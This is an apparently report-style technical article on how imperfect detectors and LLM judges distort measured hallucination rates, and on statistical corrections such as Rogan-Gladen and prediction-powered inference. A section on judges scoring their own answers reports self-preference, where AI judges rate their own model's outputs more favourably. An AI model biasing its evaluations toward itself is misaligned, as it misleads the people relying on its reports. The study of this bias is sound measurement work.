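| Judge and prompt | Responses flagged | Measured rate | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old | 13 | 4% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5, old | 37 | 12% | 19 | 18 |
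| GPT-4o, old | 49 | 15% | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old | 73 | 23% | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new | 75 | 23% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new | 115 | 36% | 46 | 69 |

Nothing about the responses differs between the rows, yet the measured rate ranges from 4% to 36%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash both come within about two points of the human rate, but Claude's closeness is almost entirely luck. It flagged 73 responses and caught 19 of the 68 ungrounded ones, while flagging 73 at random would have caught about 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 with nearly the same number of flags.

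Accuracy is also a poor guide when most responses are grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest accuracy of the 13 combinations, 80.9%, but it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses.

The judge's prompt also has a large effect on the reported rate. GPT-5 flagged three times as many responses with a new prompt that Cheng and colleagues describe as a slightly modified version of the old one. It caught 27 more ungrounded responses and raised 51 more false alarms. A publisher could therefore triple the hallucination rates on a leaderboard by changing only the judge's prompt.

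### New judges for an old benchmark

The first version of FACTS Grounding averaged the scores given by Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second averages those given by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On the 320 test responses, the average measured hallucination rate works out at 14% with the old panel and 30% with the new one, compared with 21% from the human labels.

The new panel is the better detector, but its measured rate is no closer to the true rate. Average sensitivity rose from 24% to 58% while specificity fell from 89% to 78%, so J rose from 0.13 to 0.36. The old panel's measured rate was 7 points too low, and the new panel's is 8 points too high.

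The best model in Jacovi and colleagues' original paper, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, had a final factuality score of 83.6%. A year later, the best model in the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. Both versions gave the models the same prompts. The change of judges lowered the score of the 320 test responses by 16 points, so it could explain the whole drop even if models had not become less faithful to their documents.

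The two papers have no model in common, so they can't show how much any model's score moved. To isolate the effect of the new judges, they would have to score the old, stored responses. Running an old model again would be less conclusive, because it would write new responses. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the public announcement, calls the second version "an extended benchmark" without mentioning the new judges, so a reader would need the technical report to know that the scores are not comparable.

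#### Error rates that change with the responses

The old judges had caught a much larger share of the ungrounded responses in their first test. On the labelled responses that Jacovi and colleagues used to choose the original prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 44%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and GPT-4o 68%. On the 320 later responses, the figures were 15%, 28% and 29%. The later responses may have contained subtler errors, or the judges' prompts or settings may have differed between the tests.

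The formula gives another reason to think that the poor results don't apply to the original leaderboard. With a J of 0.13, a model that hallucinated in every response and one that never did would score only 13 points apart. The best and worst models on that leaderboard were almost 24 points apart before unhelpful responses were disqualified. Unless the judges' errors differed greatly between models, the judges must have been more accurate on those responses than on the 320 later ones.

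### When rankings survive

Many leaderboard readers only want to know which model is better. A detector with a J above zero would rank the models correctly, apart from chance errors, if its sensitivity and specificity were the same on every model's answers. The measured rates could all be wrong, but a model with a higher true rate would still have a higher measured rate.

Rankings can change when the detector's error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose model X has a true hallucination rate of 5% and often rephrases its source, while model Y has a true rate of 8% and stays close to the original wording. The detector catches 80% of both models' hallucinations, but it wrongly flags 5% of X's supported answers and only 1% of Y's because it is less accurate on heavy paraphrase. The measured rates are 8.8% for X and 7.3% for Y, so Y appears more faithful even though it hallucinates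 more often.

The original FACTS results are fairly reassuring on this point. Jacovi and colleagues published each judge's scores for the same responses from nine models. These are the hallucination rates for five of them, averaged over the public and private halves of the benchmark, before disqualification:

| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judged by GPT-4o |
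|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9% | 15% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 29% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 30% | 35% | 48% |

GPT-4o flagged about twice as many responses as Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but the judges ranked the nine models in nearly the same order. Gemini agreed with the overall ranking on all 36 pairs of models. GPT-4o reversed two pairs and Claude reversed three, all between models next to each other in the overall ranking.

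#### Vectara's detector against human rankings

The ranking from HHEM, Vectara's detector, agreed with human labels much less well than the ranking from FaithJudge, a judge that sees human-labelled examples for the same article. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models in FaithBench by the number of summaries that annotators had labelled as hallucinated, counting unwanted, questionable and benign cases. They then counted inversions, pairs of models that another ranking puts in the opposite order. The HHEM ranking on Vectara's leaderboard had 16 inversions, and the FaithJudge ranking had six.

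The ten models form 45 pairs. A reader who used HHEM's ranking to choose the better model in each pair would have disagreed with the annotators on 36% of the pairs, compared with 13% for FaithJudge's ranking. A random ranking would disagree on half the pairs on average, so HHEM's ranking was better than chance.

The comparison puts HHEM at a disadvantage, though, because FaithJudge ranked the models on the same 75 articles as the annotators, while HHEM's ranking came from the full leaderboard, where most articles are easier. Some models may really do better than others on ordinary articles but worse on difficult ones, so the ten inversions between the two rankings mix the effect of the detector with the effect of the dataset.

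FaithJudge's errors also vary by model. It flagged fewer summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than the annotators had labelled as unwanted, which would make those three models look better than they are.

#### A comparison that depended on the judge

In the November 2026 pilot on partly covered questions, Mohammadi had two judges score the same responses. The main measure was the share of question parts that a model handled correctly, either by answering from the supplied material alone or by leaving a part unanswered if the material didn't cover it.

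Without an instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%, as judged by Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% interval for Haiku's lead was 1 to 19 points. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the scores were 30% and 32%, and the interval ran from 11 points in Llama's favour to 8 points in Haiku's. A paper that used only the first judge could have reported that Haiku was better, though the second judge's scores show no clear difference.

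Mohammadi calls the first result fragile because its interval only just excludes zero. Most of the change came from covered parts where a model answered correctly but added an unsupported claim. The Haiku judge found such claims in about a quarter of the covered parts for both models, while the Sonnet judge found them in 56% for Haiku and 41% for Llama. These were also the cases where the judges' labels differed most from Mohammadi's own.

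Another conclusion from the same data did hold under both judges. The source-only instruction cut Llama's rate of unsupported claims from 90% to 6% according to the Haiku judge, and from 93% to 9% according to the Sonnet judge.

### Judges that score their own answers

Haiku judged its own answers in that pilot, so the results may reflect self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model. When a stricter judge replaced it, the rate of added claims rose by 31 points for Haiku and by 15 for Llama. Self-preference could explain the larger rise for Haiku. But the Haiku judge was lenient with both models, and the two write differently, so Haiku's additions may have been harder to notice. Mohammadi concludes that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

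A judge from a third developer can help show whether the other two judges favour their own models. In the original FACTS results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 1 point higher than GPT-4o under the Gemini judge and almost 7 points higher under the Claude judge. Under the GPT-4o judge, GPT-4o scored half a point higher than Claude. Relative to the Gemini judge, both judges favoured their own model, Claude by more. The Gemini judge showed little sign of favouring Gemini 1.5 Pro over Claude, since the gap it found between them was about the same as the GPT-4o judge's.

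Jacovi and colleagues found that, on average across their judges, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher than other models' responses. This effect is small compared with the differences in the judges' overall strictness, but large enough to swap adjacent models on a leaderboard.

Self-preference doesn't always appear. Tamber and colleagues ran FaithJudge with three different judges on 511 answers from each of the same three models:

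- o3-mini-high flagged 64 of its own answers and 52 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31 of its own and 29 of o3-mini-high's.
- Llama 4 Maverick flagged 110 of its own, more than it flagged for either of the others.

None of the three judges ranked itself first, but they differed widely in strictness. The hallucination rate for o3-mini-high was 5.7%, 12.5% or 18.4%, depending on the judge. The judges differed this much even with good, human-labelled examples in their prompts.

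#### What a mixed panel can fix

A common way to limit the effect of a judge's favouritism is to average the scores of several judges from different companies. With three judges, each one's favouritism counts a third as much. Jacovi and colleagues consider this averaging essential, despite the extra cost, when the judges are also among the models being tested.

A panel cannot correct errors that its members share. Because the measured-rate formula is linear, the average of several judges' rates equals the rate from a single detector with their average sensitivity and specificity. The old FACTS panel had judges from three companies, but their average sensitivity on the 320 responses was only 24%.

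A majority vote can discard one judge's mistake entirely. In tests by Tamber et al., a vote of three judges raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth summaries from 84.9% for o3-mini-high alone to 88.0%, but lowered it on question answering from 85.4% to 83.8%. They kept a single judge to save money.

One judge may be enough for easier tasks. Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone gave the same rankings as a panel with o3 and Grok 4 on the part of the FACTS suite that tests factual recall, where the judge only compares a reply with a short reference answer. Judges have much more room to disagree when they check a long response against a long document.

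### What changed on Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard has used several versions of its detector and two sets of articles. The first change seems to have affected only the detector, so it is especially useful for seeing how the detector affects the reported rate.

The November 2023 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used HHEM-1.0. In 2024, Vectara replaced it with HHEM-2.1, which detected hallucinations better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did, according to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*. The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still included several of the original models:

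| Model | HHEM-1.0, November 2023 | HHEM-2.1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |

For all four models, the share of articles summarised and the average summary length, to a tenth of a word, are the same in both editions. Vectara almost certainly rescored the same summaries. If so, the whole difference between the columns comes from the detector.

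The GPT models' rates fell under the new detector while the Llama models' rose, so the detector was not simply stricter or more lenient. Llama 2 7B seemed to hallucinate about twice as often as GPT-4 in 2023, and six times as often by 2025. The order of these four models stayed the same, but the wider gap would have given a customer a much stronger reason to pay GPT-4's higher price.

Some rankings changed. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reported that its small Neural Chat 7B led the early leaderboard with a rate of 2.8%, ahead of GPT-4 at 3%. In the 2025 edition, Neural Chat's rate is 2.6% and GPT-4's is 1.8%. The comparison isn't clean, because the listed version of Neural Chat may be a different one. The original 0.2-point lead was also only about two summaries, since Vectara's notes on the method say it calculated these rates on the 831 articles that every model had summarised.

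By August 2025, the top 25 models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.9%, a difference of about 11 summaries. Vectara gave this narrow range as a reason for building a new dataset.

#### Longer articles and a new detector at once

The new leaderboard, launched in late 2025, changed at least four things:

- **Articles:** the number rose from 1,000 to more than 7,700. They are up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals.
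- **Prompt:** the old one asked for a concise summary of the core information. The new one also forbids inference and limits the length.
- **Denominator:** each model's rate now covers all the articles it summarised, instead of only those that every model summarised.
- **Detector:** the leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software company's description of the project.

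Most rates went up, some of them sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led Vectara's launch results with 3.3%, up from 2.9% on the old leaderboard. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had been slightly ahead of it at 2.4%, but rose to above 10%. Grok 4 went from 4.8% to above 10%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%.

Vectara attributes the rise to the harder articles. Its breakdown supports this, because the same detector gave consistently higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones. But that result does not rule out a detector effect, because a detector may also raise more false alarms on long or technical texts.

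The rate for gpt-oss-120b at least quadrupled, while Flash-Lite's barely moved. An equal rise in false alarms for every model would not explain that difference. Either some models do much worse on difficult articles, or they write about them in a way that the detector tends to flag. The published rates are consistent with both explanations.

Vectara could separate the effects by running both detectors on both sets of summaries:

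| | HHEM-2.1 | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old articles and prompt | August 2025 rates | Old summaries, scored again |
| New articles and prompt | New summaries, scored again | Current rates |

Differences between the columns would come from the detector, and differences between the rows would come from the articles and the prompt. The models would not need to write new summaries, and running a small classifier on the stored ones takes little compute.

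#### Two leaderboards, one model

Other leaderboards give very different rates for the same models. FaithJudge failed 12 of o3-mini-high's 150 summaries of RAGTruth news articles (8%) and 15 of GPT-4o's (10%). In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's leaderboard, which also used mostly news articles, the two models had rates of 0.8% and 1.5%.

Part of the gap comes from the dataset, because Tamber and colleagues left out articles on which none of RAGTruth's original models had hallucinated. The detector probably explains some of the rest. If the measured rate is 0.8%, at most 0.8% of summaries can be false alarms. But the rate doesn't show how many hallucinations the detector missed, and HHEM-2.1's open version did poorly on RAGTruth summaries.

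### When the raw rate is good enough

Uncorrected rates can still show that one model hallucinates less than another if both answered the same prompts, the same version of the detector scored their answers, and the gap is too large to be explained by differences in the detector's error rates on the two models.

A tester can judge whether a gap between two models' measured rates reflects a real difference by working out how large a gap the detector's errors alone could produce. Suppose both models have a true rate of 5%. The detector catches 60% of one model's hallucinations and 80% of the other's, and wrongly flags 2% of the first model's supported answers and 7% of the second's. The measured rates are then 4.9% and 10.7%, a gap of about 6 points. If the tester thinks the detector's errors are unlikely to differ between models by more than this, a gap of 10 points is good evidence of a real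 difference, but a gap of 3 points is not.

In Vectara's August 2025 edition, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 1.8% and Falcon-7B-Instruct had 29.9%. A detector is very unlikely to produce a gap that large between two equally faithful models. But the difference between GPT-4o at 1.5% and GPT-4 at 1.8% could disappear with a new detector or even a new sample of articles. With 831 articles, a rate near 2% has a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point, before accounting for detector errors.

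Raw rates also work well for spotting sudden changes. A company that checks its assistant every week with a fixed detector and similar questions doesn't need to know the true rate to notice that the measured one has jumped from 6% to 15%. It should keep some old answers and score them again whenever the detector, its prompt or the provider's model changes. If the rate for those old answers jumps too, the detector has changed. If it stays the same, the company should look for the cause in the assistant, its documents or the questions.

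## Estimating the true rate from an imperfect detector

A law firm can use a detector's raw rate to notice that an assistant has suddenly become worse, but not to learn whether the assistant goes wrong in 5% or 15% of its answers. For that, people have to label some answers by hand. With a few hundred labels, the firm can estimate the true rate from the detector's count over thousands of answers, although the estimate is often much less precise than the size of the full dataset suggests.

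### Working backwards from the measured rate

The measured rate equals the detector's false-alarm rate plus J times the true rate. A tester who knows the detector's sensitivity and specificity can solve that equation for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Take the stricter detector from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, which reported a rate of 13.5%:

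$$\frac{0.135 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.035}{0.70} = 0.05$$

The true rate is 5%. The lenient detector in that example (sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.98) reported 4.9% for the same model, and the formula also corrects that to 5% (0.029 / 0.58).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan-Gladen estimator for language-model judges. Like the FACTS papers, it treats a correct response as the positive class, whereas all the figures below treat an error as the positive class. This difference swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves J unchanged.

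Dividing by J also magnifies errors in the measured rate. A one-point error becomes 1.4 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.70, and almost 8 points when J is 0.13, the average for the original FACTS judges on the 320 labelled responses. Variance grows with 1/J², so halving J quadruples the variance and doubles the width of the interval. When J is zero, the formula gives no estimate.

### An interval that covers both samples

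In practice the tester estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, and those estimates have errors of their own. Suppose the strict detector flags 270 of a model's 2,000 answers. The calibration set, left over from earlier tests, has 100 hallucinated answers, of which the detector flagged 80, and 400 supported ones, of which it flagged 40. Writing $r$ for the measured rate, $\pi$ for the corrected rate, $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity, $n$ for the number of scored answers, and $m_h$ and $m_s$ for the hallucinated and supported answers in the calibration set, the variance is approximately:

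$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{n} + \pi^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_h} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s}\right]$$

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 scored answers | 0.135 × 0.865 / 2,000 | 0.000058 |
| Sensitivity | 0.05² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 100 | 0.000004 |
| Specificity | 0.95² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 400 | 0.000203 |
| Total | | 0.000265 |

Dividing the total by J² (0.49) gives 0.00054. The square root is 2.3 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.4% to 9.6%.

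That is a wide interval for 2,000 scored answers and 500 human labels, but the narrower alternatives are wrong. An interval around the raw rate runs from 12.0% to 15.0% and misses the true rate of 5%. Correcting the rate but treating sensitivity and specificity as exact gives 2.9% to 7.1%, which is less than half as wide as the data justify. In 10,000 simulations per setting, Lee and colleagues found that their corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, as it should. The interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled.

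(Their version of the interval also adds a few artificial observations to each count, which makes it more reliable for small samples. For this example it gives 0.1% to 9.4%.)

In the table, three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because nearly all the answers are supported and the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. Labelling another 1,200 supported answers would reduce the margin from 4.6 to 3.0 points, whereas scoring an unlimited number of answers would only reduce it to 4.0. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between hallucinated and supported answers, starting from a pilot of about ten of each. For this example, the rule would assign roughly 90 of the 500 labels to hallucinated answers and 410 to supported ones.

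### Impossible rates

If a detector flags a smaller share of answers than its estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative hallucination rate. With the strict detector, this happens whenever the measured rate is below 10%. The true rate can't be negative, so either the sample had unusually few false alarms or the specificity estimate is too low.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports hallucination rates for four language models that recommended films, toys and local businesses. A hallucination was a recommended item that was not in the catalogue, and a language-model judge decided which items were missing. The measured rates for films were between 0.6% and 2.7%, but correcting for the judge's errors made three of the four rates negative.

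Three of the corrected rates were negative because the measured rates were lower than the judge's estimated false-alarm rate of 2.5%. The published error figures imply that this estimate came from one mistake, when the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 films in the catalogue. If the judge had accepted that film, none of the corrected rates would have been negative. Ravikumar instead attributes the negative rates to the calibration set, which had only three films from outside the catalogue.

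A common remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when estimating how often items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. GPT-5.4 had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in the calibration set, so any measured rate below its false positive rate of 3.2% became zero. The study also calculated intervals by bootstrap, which repeats an estimate on many random resamples of the data. Each of the 10,000 rounds resampled the papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applied the formula again. When the estimate is zero, the upper end of such an interval shows how high the rate could still be.

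### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the calibration set only to estimate the detector's error rates. If the labelled answers are a random sample from the model being tested, they also give a direct estimate of its hallucination rate, but the formula does not use it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this direct estimate.

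Suppose a model has written 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them and find hallucinations in 9%. The detector flags 14% of those 200, but only 12% of all 10,000. PPI adds the human rate to the detector's rate on everything, and subtracts the detector's rate on the labelled sample:

$$9\% + 12\% - 14\% = 7\%$$

The detector's rate was 2 points higher on the labelled sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a larger share of hallucinations. PPI therefore lowers the rate from the human labels by 2 points. Subtracting the detector's 5-point overestimate on the labelled answers from its overall rate of 12% gives the same result, 7%.

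The detector does not have to be accurate for this to work. Even a biased detector has, on average, the same bias in the random sample as in the full set, and the subtraction removes it. A bad detector can make the estimate less precise, though, because the difference between 12% and 14% may be mostly noise. PPI++, a later version, multiplies the difference by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate} + \lambda \times (\text{detector's overall rate} - \text{its rate on the sample})$$

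A weight of 0 ignores the detector, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. In the example, a weight of 0.5 gives 8%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, so the tester can choose the one that gives the smallest variance. When the scored answers greatly outnumber the labelled ones, that weight is approximately:

$$\lambda = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,J}{r(1-r)}$$

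When J is near zero, the weight is also near zero, so PPI++ relies on the human labels, whereas Rogan-Gladen would break down. The tester has to estimate the weight from the labelled sample, which is risky when the sample is tiny. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software for these calculations that does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels.

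### How much the detector helps

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods for a calibration set drawn at random from the answers under test. They proved that, in large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard estimator beats PPI++ with the best weight when labels are yes or no. The margins below come from their variance formulas, for 500 random human labels and an unlimited number of detector labels:

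| Method | Strict detector, true rate 5% | Lenient detector, true rate 5% | Strict detector, true rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 | ±4.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.8 | ±2.6 | ±4.2 |
| PPI | ±2.7 | ±1.7 | ±3.2 |
| PPI++, best weight | ±1.7 | ±1.5 | ±2.9 |

At a true rate of 5%, ignoring the strict detector works better than using it with Rogan-Gladen or ordinary PPI. Even with PPI++, it improves the estimate only as much as about 125 extra human labels would. The lenient detector has a lower J (0.58 against 0.70) but matches the benefit of about 260 extra labels, because it raises so few false alarms. A low J is a good warning that the correction may be unstable, but J does not show which detector saves more labels.

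Arawjo suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is above 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The strict detector's squared correlation is 0.20 when the true rate is 5% and 0.48 when it is 30%, so the same detector can be useful for a model that hallucinates often and nearly worthless for one that rarely does. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that the gains from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice, and this dependence on the true rate may be part of the reason.

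Lee and colleagues also calculated when Rogan-Gladen gives a better estimate than human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 96% when the true rate is 5%, and at least 93% when it is 10%. Few of the detectors tested on RAGTruth or FaithBench come close to these thresholds. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was good enough for Rogan-Gladen to improve on human labels at any true rate. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

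Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena, with three pairs of models and only 40 to 50 human labels per pair. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals for how often users preferred one model to the other were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

#### When the labels come from another set of answers

Rogan-Gladen's one advantage over PPI is that it can use old labels even if the hallucination rate has changed since, as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity have not. PPI can't do this because it assumes that the labelled answers represent the ones under test.

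Suppose a company labelled its calibration set when its assistant hallucinated in 15% of answers and the strict detector flagged 20.5% of all answers. The company has since reduced the true rate to 5%, and the detector now flags 13.5%. Rogan-Gladen correctly gives 5%. PPI gives 15% + 13.5% − 20.5% = 8%. PPI++ is further off, at about 11%, because it relies more heavily on the outdated rate from the human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where accuracy differed between the calibration and test sets.

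A tester who can label a random sample of the current answers should use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is for reusing labels from earlier answers, and it depends on the detector making errors at the same rates on the current answers as on the earlier ones.

### Choosing which answers to label

If the true hallucination rate is 10%, a random sample of 200 answers contains only about 20 hallucinations. The rate estimated from human labels then has a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The detector's sensitivity is estimated from only those 20 or so hallucinations, so an estimate of 80% has a margin of about 18 percentage points. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the general problem that random sampling is unbiased but has high variance when defects are rare.

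Annotators can use the detector to choose which answers to label. Suppose the strict detector flags 1,700 of 10,000 answers. Annotators check 100 flagged answers and find 47 hallucinations, then check 100 unflagged ones and find 2. This gives them 49 hallucinations to study, compared with about 20 if they had checked 200 answers chosen at random.

The raw share, 49 of 200, is 24.5%, which is far too high, so the tester has to scale up the counts, as when estimating sensitivity from such a sample. Each flagged label stands for 17 answers and each unflagged one for 83:

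$$\frac{47 \times 17 + 2 \times 83}{10{,}000} = \frac{799 + 166}{10{,}000} = 9.7\%$$

With the same 200 labels, this design has a margin of about 3.0 points, compared with 4.2 for the random sample. (Applying PPI++ to the random sample would bring its margin to about 3.5.)

Labeling almost nothing but flagged answers would make the estimate less precise than random sampling. With 180 flagged and 20 unflagged answers, the annotators would find about 85 hallucinations, but the margin of error would grow to 5.7 points. Each unflagged label would stand for 415 answers, so a single hallucination among the 20 would add more than 4 points to the estimate.

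*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version of this method, which Pinterest has used every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest gives items with higher risk scores a higher chance of selection, then divides each item's contribution to the estimate by that chance. In three policy areas, selecting items this way raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but very heavy use made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did.

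Pinterest uses language models to label the sampled items, so the result may still need correcting for their errors. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured rate. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The strict detector is far past that threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a measured rate of 13.5%.

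### When the detector's error rates change

Reusing old labels assumes that the detector errs as often on the new answers as on the old ones. This assumption can fail badly. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) estimated judges' error rates on a full test set and used them to correct accuracy scores on easier subsets. Of the 35 corrected accuracies, 30 were above 100%, and for 28 of those the whole 95% interval was above 100%. More labels would not have fixed this, because the full set's error rates did not apply to those subsets.

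A detector's errors can also cluster by the conditions in which a model wrote its answers. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) tested a detector of numerical hallucinations against human labels. For one type of hallucination, the detector missed 46.6% of the human-confirmed cases, and 32 of its 34 misses came from a single experimental condition. The average sensitivity of 53% might therefore be inaccurate both for that condition and for the others.

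#### One calibration for two models

One shortcut is to estimate the detector's sensitivity and specificity from one model's labeled answers and apply them to every other model on a leaderboard. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. The benchmark has an answer key, so the true error rates are known, but it does not test grounded generation.

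Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 717 biology questions with written reasoning. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler set aside a random third of the questions for calibration. For the shared calibration, he used only Qwen's labels, treating Qwen as an existing model with labels and Gemma 3 as a new one without any.

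The table gives Gemma 3's error rate minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Gemma 3 actually made fewer errors, so the true difference is negative.

| | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| True difference | −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Uncorrected | +12.7 (7.9 to 17.3) | +11.5 (6.3 to 16.5) |
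| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | +33.0 (19.4 to 49.3) | +21.8 (11.7 to 34.1) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | +0.2 (−52.8 to 63.5) | +6.6 (−34.6 to 64.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −14.9 (−23.7 to −5.9) | −13.7 (−22.4 to −4.2) |

With the shared calibration, the better model's error rate appears 22 or 33 points higher, depending on the judge, and both intervals exclude zero. The uncorrected difference already had the wrong sign, mainly because the judges wrongly failed about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1–3% of Qwen's. A shared correction can't fix the sign because it subtracts the same false-alarm rate from both models' scores and divides both by the same J, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. With Mistral Large as the judge, this is 12.7 / 0.38, or about 33 points.

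Separate calibrations remove the false confidence, but they leave Rogan-Gladen's intervals more than 98 percentage points wide. PPI++ gets the direction of the gap right but overstates its size. Because the judges are so weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels for the calibration questions, which probably favoured Gemma 3 by chance.

The same thing can happen with good detectors and real hallucinations. In the earlier example, model X, which paraphrases heavily, had a true rate of 5% but a measured rate of 8.8% because of extra false alarms. Model Y had a true rate of 8% and a measured rate of 7.3%. Correcting both with Y's calibration gives 9.8% for X and the correct 8.0% for Y, so X still wrongly ranks as worse, and the gap between the models grows.

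Fiedler recommends calculating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. Passing it is not enough, though, as the mathematics questions show. The models were almost tied there, and the 95% intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. But after the shared correction, Gemma 3 still appeared to make 6 to 9 points more errors, with intervals that excluded a tie. Two detectors' J values can also match while their false-alarm rates differ, so it makes sense to compare sensitivity and specificity as well.

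### A reported rate of zero

No correction can recover the true rate from a detector that never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 separate defects.

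A measured rate of zero gives a Rogan-Gladen estimate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity and specificity. An interval helps only if the sensitivity is known. If the check were known to catch one in five defective conversations and never raise a false alarm, zero flags in 100 conversations would mean the true rate was probably below about 15%. But it caught none of the 23 defects in that batch, so its sensitivity there could have been zero, in which case even a true rate of 100% would fit the result.

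Part of the cause was that the developers had not connected the language model's scores to the pass-or-fail check, which covered only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The model often flagged problems when it scored the conversations, and in a larger set it recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much language-model judges miss. It still supports testing a detector on known hallucinations before trusting a very low rate.

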